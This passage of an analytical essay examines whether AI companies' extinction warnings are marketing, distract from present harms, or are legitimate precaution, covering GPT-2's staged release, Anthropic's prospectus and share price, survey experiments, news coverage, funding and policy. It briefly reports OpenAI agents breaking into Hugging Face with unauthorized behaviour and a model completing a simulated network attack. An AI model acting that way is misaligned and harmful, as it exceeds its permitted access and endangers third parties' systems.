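In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fairly fluent prose. It published a small version and withheld the full one, saying it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a machine too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In November, after two graduate students had built a copy, it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

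OpenAI did gain attention from its warning about GPT-2, and in July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. But OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it cannot have been trying to impress customers directly. Releasing a model in stages also resembles the way security researchers delay publishing the details of a software flaw. The warning was too strong for GPT-2, whose prose often wandered off the subject, but later models did make it very cheap to produce fake reviews and spam. OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-2 could cause human extinction.

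Anthropic made a much more dramatic claim in April 2026, when it said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave access to selected organizations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their systems first. This was excellent advertising, because the world's biggest buyers of software learned that Anthropic had something powerful and that only some of them could have it.

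The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. These results came from testers who were not selling the model, and they substantiate a claim about its power of the kind Bender called unsubstantiated, though they do not confirm everything people said about Mythos in the press.

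Anthropic also lost something by withholding the model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot check that estimate. The restriction was also imperfect, because an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic probably lost some sales and gained a great deal of publicity.

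### The prospectus

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic said it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft of the filing required before a company sells shares to the public. Coxon's resignation in September made people curious about its contents. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the possible end of civilization, which it called "a doozy of a risk factor". The filing became public on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gave its total length as 335 pages.

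Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list was still long. Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September and compared it with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to the Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, risks took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's main text (31%), compared with about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's (14%).

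The famous phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is more cautious in context. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, in which Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers fail to build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic did not state how likely this was. Many headlines left out the condition and the people who had raised the concerns, so readers got the impression that the company had called its own products a threat to human existence. Anthropic was blunter about the present, writing that its safeguards were incomplete, that people had already got round them, and that its best models could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

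American law gives any company a strong reason to write like this. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was honest. Courts have held that a hopeful forecast does not mislead investors if the company put clear, specific warnings beside it. After an AI disaster, shareholders who had been given such warnings would find it hard to argue in court that the company had hidden the risk.

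This protection has limits. A vague warning gives a company little of it, and one that calls something possible when it has already happened may be misleading. A prospectus also doesn't protect Anthropic from people injured by its products, who could quote it as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

The warning in the prospectus is therefore poor evidence for the marketing charge. Anthropic placed it in a list of reasons for not buying the shares, and the law is enough to explain why it is there. For the same reason, the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Once Hubinger had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%, a careful lawyer would have included the subject whatever the directors thought of it. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence and set itself apart from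 its rivals by doing so, whereas the company can be held to a prospectus in court. That is a reason to think the company could defend the warning, but the warning was so hedged that defending it would not be difficult.

The same document contains better evidence that Anthropic expects to benefit from its reputation. The company wrote that building trustworthy AI was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But it also said the returns on its safety work were unclear, and it did not disclose how much it was spending on that work.

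Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. This disclosure would have interested Beck, who thought that modern societies were creating dangers too large to insure.

### The shares since the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported. Six days later they touched $73.85, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

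On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At first sight, a rise in the share price after a safety announcement is just what one would expect if the warnings were marketing.

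*Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, makes that case. It says investors read the delay as a sign of strength. It also says they came to see Anthropic as a symbol of what AI could do when the company published research suggesting that AI was making progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By 4 December the shares had reached $126. But the article offers no evidence of what investors were thinking, and it names other causes for the rise. On the day of the delay, a stock index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes, which forces some funds to buy the shares, and an analyst predicted strong growth. Tech Trenches, though hostile to Anthropic, concedes that it cannot say how much of the rise the essay caused.

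Even if the encryption research did raise the share price, investors may have been paying for mathematical ability, which a company can advertise without frightening anyone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that the shares rose to a record even though American agencies said at the time that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use.

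To properly measure the effect on Anthropic's shares, a researcher would have to compare them with those of similar companies around many warnings and exclude days with other important news, which would leave few cases. To measure the effect on sales, a company could show its warnings to randomly chosen potential customers and see whether they bought more than the rest. Neither Bode nor Kayser-Bril reports either measurement. They infer the benefit from the publicity, which is reasonable as a guess but doesn't establish how large the benefit is or even whether warnings help more than they hurt.

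Tech Trenches relies instead on timing. Amodei's September essay came ten days before Anthropic released a new model, and his November essay came eleven days after its shares began trading. The article admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this and says it doesn't need to. But it would need that proof to use the timing as evidence of a motive, because Anthropic was doing something newsworthy most of the time. It released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fall within eleven days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had about a six in seven chance of looking suspicious.

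### People with nothing to sell

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published a long reply to the charge, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026). He points out that many of the people who warn about extinction do not work for AI companies. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he risked losing about $2 million in shares. Alexander also cites a large survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

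Alexander overstates his case when he says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those inside the companies, because he gives no figures for company staff for comparison. People who sell no AI can also have other interests, such as attracting donations to a campaign or readers to their writing. But none of them gains when a business buys a subscription to Claude, so a wish to sell AI cannot explain their warnings.

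Some of the people most afraid of extinction have become a nuisance to the AI companies. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe laboratory, and on the day of the listing more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, as Nolan reported. If Anthropic spread fear of extinction to win support, it seems to have won little from these people.

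Alexander's other main argument is that the executives were worried before they had companies. He cites an October 2013 discussion about the dangers of superintelligence between Amodei, who was not then working in technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about them. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to prevent an arms race. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

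These records make it very unlikely that the executives invented the danger to sell their products, but they don't rule out every commercial motive. Fear of what Google might do with AI helped OpenAI to attract money and researchers before it had a product. People may also hold a belief sincerely and mention it more often when it is useful. However, Altman stopped giving such warnings for a while after ChatGPT became a huge success, which is odd if warnings help to sell chatbots. In late 2023 he said he did not think that everyone would go extinct, and he did not mention extinction in a long essay on AI the following year.

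If a leaked email proved that an executive had talked about extinction only to raise the share price, it would discredit only his word. Bode denies that AI will become sentient and try to kill everyone, but most of his article is about the executives' greed, which cannot show that he is right.

### Acts that cost money

A company can easily issue warnings it does not believe, so people who want to know whether it means them often look for costly signals, acts that would be expensive for a company that did not believe its own warnings. Some of OpenAI's actions may qualify. It paused parts of its training during 2026, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An unreleased model earns nothing while competitors gain ground.

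A company that cared only about profit might also have halted the rollout. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI said it had to weigh the new model's abilities against its unauthorized behaviour. Customers are likely to sue if the software they buy attacks strangers' computers. Halting the rollout is good evidence that OpenAI took this behaviour seriously, but much weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

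Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's six-week delay in training the model, because they never saw the original date and will not see the day training begins. Anthropic had also disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off the training by more than a month, so the November announcement was only partly new. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous. Amodei called the delay substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, which is expensive if they stay there, but its finished products went on sale as usual.

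The best evidence against Anthropic is a promise it dropped. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough by its own standards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the promise to stop unilaterally, arguing that this would do little good if less careful companies carried on. That may be correct, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. The promise barely constrained the company while its models were too weak to trigger it, and Anthropic dropped it as the constraint was becoming serious.

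On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot overrule them if they keep that promise. But the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. According to The Tech Portal, $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company can hardly pay those bills without releasing new models, and it told investors that continuous releases were part of staying at the frontier. This need for money is a much better explanation for Anthropic dropping its promise to stop than for Amodei's worry about superintelligence, which he already had in 2013.

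## The charge that the warnings distract from present harms

Sincere warnings can still do damage if they take attention away from other problems that need it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this complaint in Undark in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. He knew many of the signatories and thought most were genuinely worried. But money and attention are finite, he wrote, so anyone who puts a speculative danger first leaves less of both for the harms AI already causes. He listed biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs, growing inequality and enormous energy use.

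The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Calo made a version of it with Kate Crawford in *Nature* in 2016, and in 2022 the experts consulted for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. The complaint became common in the summer of 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*.

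### The steps of the argument

Calo's argument, put a little more formally, has four steps:

1. People have limited attention for the harms of AI.
2. Extinction warnings take some of it.
3. The share they take comes from harms that are already occurring.
4. Those harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would, and people do less about them.

Few people would deny that attention is limited and that extinction warnings take some of it. The dispute is over whether they take it from present harms, and limited attention alone doesn't settle that. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, but she may instead drop one about football. A reader frightened by the extinction story may become curious about AI and read about the hiring software next.

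The conclusion also depends on how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. If concern about bias rises after 2023, a critic can still say that it would have risen faster without the talk of extinction. This is a fair point, but critics need evidence of their own to support it. They cannot simply point to a neglected harm, because people neglected plenty of harms before anyone warned about AI.

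The word "distract" also implies that the attention should have stayed where it was. A fire alarm interrupts a lecture, but the interruption is justified if the building is on fire. Calo thought the risk of extinction was low, but someone who puts it at 10% could accept all four steps and still think the shift of attention was right. People can still investigate whether the warnings displace other concerns without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

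"Attention" can mean how much individuals worry, what the news covers, what funders pay researchers to study, or what governments discuss and put into law. One can change without the others. For example, voters may worry about biased software as much as ever while a ministry closes the office that investigates it. Neither a survey of voters nor the ministry's budget would show both the worry and the closure.

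### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence about individuals comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. None of the 10,800 participants took part in more than one experiment.

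One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, with a few lines of text under each. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

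The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. An adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
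| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
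| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing immediate harm, and may have made them think it was more capable. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but expected both to have about the same impact.

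The result that favours the critics comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and there was a slight rise in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.16 points, so any effect is probably small. The article's title is still a bit too confident. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

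A more basic limit of the experiments is that rating the risks does not require participants to choose between them. A participant can give both dangers nine out of ten, even though she has limited time to campaign against them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two experiments to rank the risks and to consider signing a petition, which comes closer to a choice, but their published analysis of distraction relies on the ratings. People who read five headlines once and answer questions straight away may also react differently from people who have read such headlines for years.

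The result is good evidence against the idea that extinction warnings make individuals stop caring about present harms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues accept this in their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, but treat the effects on public agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. They are right to do so, because none of the 10,800 participants was deciding what a parliament would debate or which research a foundation would fund.

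### What the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 47,731 negative impacts of AI from 16,312 articles and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks made up 50.6%, existential risks 7.24% and environmental risks 1.86%.

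These figures make it hard to argue that extinction had taken over the news. Critics who worry about energy use have a better case than those who worry about jobs, since existential risks got almost four times as much coverage as environmental ones. But the figures do not show that coverage of existential risks displaced coverage of environmental ones, and data centres had not yet become a major political issue. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls.

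A comparison over time would be more useful. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the *frames*, the kinds of situation that words call to mind, in articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The "Warning" frame became up to three times as common, while the "Predicament" frame, in which somebody is already in a bad situation, fell to 61% of its earlier share.

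This looks a little like what the critics describe, with more talk of what might happen and less of people already in trouble. But the researchers could not explain the fall, and the frame does not single out harms that AI has caused. A frame's share of coverage can also fall while the number of articles using it rises. If a newspaper published 1,000 articles on AI one year and 3,000 the next, a frame that fell from 10% of them to 6% would still have gone from 100 articles to 180.

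In another comparison of countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found socioeconomic and environmental risks in 37.3% of American articles and 36.8% of British ones. The share was higher in South Africa (44.6%) and lower in India (28.9%). American and British reporters have covered the extinction debate heavily, and these figures don't suggest that they neglected jobs and inequality as a result. This is weak evidence, though, because countries differ in many other ways.

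### Who gets the money

Money is the clearest case of a limited resource, because a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two organizations. Few people have looked at the funding figures. Someone who works in AI governance did so in late 2023, and disclosed being closer to those who worry about extinction than to those who work on present harms. This affinity is a reason to check the person's analysis, but the grants are public.

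In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, Dylan Baker's employer, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, but did not say by when.

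So the immediate collapse in funding that some critics might have feared did not happen. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement. The figures also end in 2023, cover only a few organizations, and exclude government and company spending. Nor do they show how much more the same funders would have given if nobody had talked about extinction.

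The same analysis looked at Google searches for 14 topics connected with present harms, including campaigners, organizations and the harms themselves. Searches for 11 of them were higher after extinction had been in the news than in the months before. The author then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the general rise of interest in AI, and estimated that searches for extinction raised interest in two of the topics (Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League), lowered it in two (copyright and "AI ethics") and had no clear effect on the other ten. The method assumes that no hidden factor drove several kinds of search at once, an assumption the author admitted was unlikely to hold. Campaigners on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Together, these findings are weak evidence against a large distraction effect in 2023.

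Researchers are harder to move between fields than money is. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers in AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms, with papers in AI safety. For instance, only the ethics papers discussed ways for affected people to take part in decisions, and methods for tracing the circuits inside a model appeared mainly in the safety papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also found that the two fields work separately. Someone who studies circuits could not easily switch to interviewing rejected job applicants, so a grant for safety research probably takes few established researchers away from ethics. The grant may have more effect on students, who have not yet chosen a field.

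### Summits and laws

The charge is strongest when it concerns governments. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. They grouped the risks and harms they found into 14 kinds, from discrimination and privacy violations to the exploitation of workers and natural resources. Researchers had documented many of these in detail, but the most prominent international initiatives, such as Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, gave priority to technical safety and speculative catastrophes. The team called this mismatch a "visibility gap".

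This version of the charge could hold even if the public were not confused about anything. A few officials decide what a summit will discuss, and the number of sessions is limited. At the British summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, such as misuse and loss of control, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. People harmed by existing systems are also much less likely to be invited than the head of an AI company. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy people in the global North decide which fears count, although disinformation had already done harm in countries such as Kenya.

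The organizers replied that they did not mean to minimize bias or job losses, and that existing international processes and national governments could deal with these better. A single summit can reasonably focus on one set of problems, but the reply holds up only if those other processes actually address the rest. The G7 did ask developers, in a voluntary code of conduct, to assess harmful bias as well as catastrophic risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave far more room to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, so the British agenda did not become permanent.

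In the same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This example supports the critics better, because officials did set aside a present harm in favour of what they considered more serious risks. But they were mostly talking about crime and national security, and they made the change just after the Trump administration had taken office and begun to attack efforts against bias in AI, so fear of extinction was at most one cause among several.

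Legislation gives less support to the charge. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the dangers of the most capable models. In the same year, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy, though bills are easy to introduce and most made no progress. The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates software that employers and police forces use. Legislators added rules for the most powerful general models during the negotiations without dropping the other rules. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from disinformation and child abuse material.

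California came close to a direct test of this charge in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He would presumably have done the reverse if extinction warnings had dominated the state's agenda. One governor's decisions are limited evidence, but critics have not produced a clear case in which legislators dropped a bill on bias or surveillance because they were focused on extinction risk.

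Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent sceptic about AI hype, once made the distraction argument. In 2025 he said he had been wrong, both about individuals and about the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were unwilling to work together. Donald Trump revoked that order, including its provisions on bias and on dangerous models, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

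### A panic with too many targets

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe another way extinction warnings might protect the people responsible for present harms. They argue that "AI" is a loose name for many technologies, including chatbots, surveillance cameras and hiring software. Talk of extinction, they say, leads people to picture all of these as a single creature that acts by itself. People then fear the creature and stop asking which company bought the software, who trained it and who approved its use. Luccioni and LaCroix call the result a moral panic that the industry's own leaders have encouraged.

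They are right that vague language can hide responsibility. A newspaper that reports "AI rejected 500 job applicants" leaves out the employer. But a news report can do this without mentioning extinction, and a careful extinction warning can name the companies and decisions involved, as Coxon's did. Their argument also depends partly on the companies' motives, which are not evidence of how much attention the warnings took from anything else.

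Their paper opens with some of the best evidence against the charge. They write that opposition to data centres had become one of the most bipartisan issues in the campaign for the November 2026 American midterms. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand were among the places that had temporarily halted construction. People objected to the strain on electricity and water, one of the present harms on Calo's list, and their protests grew in the same year that extinction warnings reached their largest audience. Lichtenberg thought anger about data centres had helped Coxon's warning spread, so a present harm may have drawn attention to extinction.

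### Whether extinction warnings mobilize anyone

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, take the danger of extinction seriously. They work for organizations that want the public to press for AI rules, but they think talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve this.

In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They did this 15 times, so each typically saw every message about three times. The method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments.

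Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives, but acknowledge that they did not test these explanations.

The ranking also has limits. It shows which messages people preferred, but a message can come last and still persuade many people, and saying that one would sign a petition is easier than signing it. Each theme had only three messages. A single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, so different wording might have helped existential risk. The test took place almost a year before Coxon's posts.

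If the ranking is roughly right, extinction warnings probably draw few campaigners away from jobs or children's safety, because they attract few people. The same researchers found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT before he killed himself, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

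A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the warnings distract officials and philanthropists, who may respond to a statement with famous signatures even if voters do not. Polls would not reveal a distraction confined to a fairly small number of powerful people. Researchers would need records of how ministries and foundations chose between proposals, which are harder to get than survey answers.

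### The philosophers' reply

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) contains the most systematic treatment of the charge so far. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the team is not neutral either. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

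For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, for example, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives also dominated policy in the tobacco and energy industries, and they did so by playing down dangers.

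They are less convincing on whether companies steer the debate. Their main evidence is that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and that OpenAI allegedly used agreements to stop employees from reporting risks to regulators. This shows that companies react to embarrassment and like to control information. A company could do both and still prefer to discuss the distant future with legislators.

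The reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues also leaves out the simplest form of the charge, which is Calo's point that money and attention are limited. They address it briefly, replying that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum" and citing the same 2023 analysis of searches and grants. That is true, but critics only need them to be zero-sum sometimes, as when a summit has only four round tables. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. Cleaning biased material out of training data might be urgent for someone concerned with discrimination but useless to someone concerned with loss of control. Their verdict that the charge is largely unsupported is a fair description of the evidence, but it would go too far to call the charge refuted.

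### Rules that serve both concerns

The two concerns compete less when the same rule helps with both. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of chatbots and suicide. Legislators who want to prevent another death like Adam Raine's might require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect employees who report problems. These rules would also help against a model that might escape its developers' control. *Mind the Gap!* finds similar overlap in research, where ethicists who want transparency and safety researchers who study the inside of models both want to know why a system does what it does.

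Rules meant to address both present harms and extinction risk still need separate provisions for each. An auditor who checks whether a model can help make a biological weapon will not discover that it rejects job applicants because of their race. A law that applies only to the largest models will miss a small program that a local council uses to detect benefit fraud. Trippenbach and colleagues also admit that legislators might stop at a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots, which would do little about discrimination or loss of control.

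On some questions the two groups want opposite things. Many people who worry about the power of large technology companies want developers to publish their models, so that outsiders can inspect and adapt them. Many who worry about catastrophe want to restrict the most capable models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A legislature deciding whether to allow publication cannot fully satisfy both.

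## The case that the warnings are legitimate anticipation

Extinction warnings could be sincere, and take nothing away from present harms, and still be mistaken. Anyone who defends them as legitimate anticipation has to give a reason for taking the danger seriously. The usual reason is a precautionary argument with four premises:

1. Some harms cannot be undone.
2. People who wait for proof of such a harm will act too late.
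3. Credible scenarios of such harms therefore deserve a public hearing before anyone has proved them.
4. Human extinction through AI is a credible scenario of this kind.

It follows only that the risk of extinction from AI deserves a public hearing, in which scientists examine the warnings, reporters question the people who issue them, and legislators consider how to respond. Someone can accept this and still oppose a pause in AI development, because the argument does not cover the drawbacks of a pause.

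### Ewald, Jonas and Dupuy

François Ewald, whom Beck quoted on the need to imagine the worst before acting, studied the history of insurance before turning to precaution. For him, precaution begins when scientists suspect a serious and irreversible harm but cannot yet prove it. On this view, a lack of proof is no longer an adequate excuse for failing to act.

This supports the third premise, but it gives people no way to rank their suspicions. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments adopted a more moderate rule. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Because the rule covers only cost-effective measures, a government can still refuse a ruinous precaution against a very doubtful harm.

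The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear" in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought people recognize evils more easily than goods, so they find out what they value by imagining its loss. Because nobody has lived through the end of humanity, he argued, people have to make an effort to imagine it and let themselves be moved by it. He also held that when experts disagree about a technology that might end human life, people should give the gloomy forecast more weight than the hopeful one. In his view, a person's right to gamble with their own life did not extend to gambling with the existence of humanity.

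Coxon's complaint that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" is close to this. Jonas's rule would probably forbid companies to build superintelligence at all, which goes much further than giving the warnings a hearing. But the rule works only when all the gloomy forecasts support the same decision. If one expert fears that AI will kill everyone and another fears a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop, the rule does not determine whom to believe.

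Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer and philosopher, argued in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism", 2002) that precaution starts from the wrong diagnosis. In his view, people often know enough about a coming disaster but do not believe what they know, so more research will not help them. He proposed that they regard the catastrophe as their actual future, as fixed as the past, so that they will work to prevent it. This is paradoxical, because if they succeed, the future they took for fixed never arrives. Dupuy recognized the paradox and spent much of the book trying to resolve it.

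Ewald asks people to doubt that an action is safe, while Dupuy asks them to treat disaster as certain. Dupuy's advice suits AI badly, because campaigners who followed it would have to present extinction as certain when few of the people who fear it think it is. His diagnosis may better fit some employees of AI companies, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and go to work as usual.

### From "if" to "then"

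None of the three offers a good test of which scenarios are credible, and two well-known objections start from this lack. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised one of them in 2007, about nanotechnology. In his account, writers say that *if* engineers achieve some breakthrough, *then* society will face a terrible problem, but they go on to discuss the problem as though the breakthrough had already happened. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) applies this objection to AI and quotes Nordmann's phrase for it, a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

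Nordmann's complaint is a fair criticism of much writing about AI. "If a company builds a superintelligence with the wrong aims, it could kill everyone" easily becomes "How do we survive the machine that will kill us?" Writers can avoid this mistake by keeping the "if" and giving evidence that the condition may be met. For example, several rich companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, although this does not show that they can.

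The sociologist Frank Furedi objects to this whole style of reasoning. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he argued that officials no longer asked how likely a harm was, only what could possibly go wrong, and so relied on imagination instead of evidence. He is right that mere possibility cannot justify a policy, because there is always a possibility on the other side. AI might kill everyone, but a plague might also kill everyone in 2060 because governments stopped the AI research that would have led to a cure. Someone who reasons from possibility alone has as much reason to speed AI up as to stop it. The invasion of Iraq shows how much harm people can do when they act against a threat merely because they cannot rule it out.

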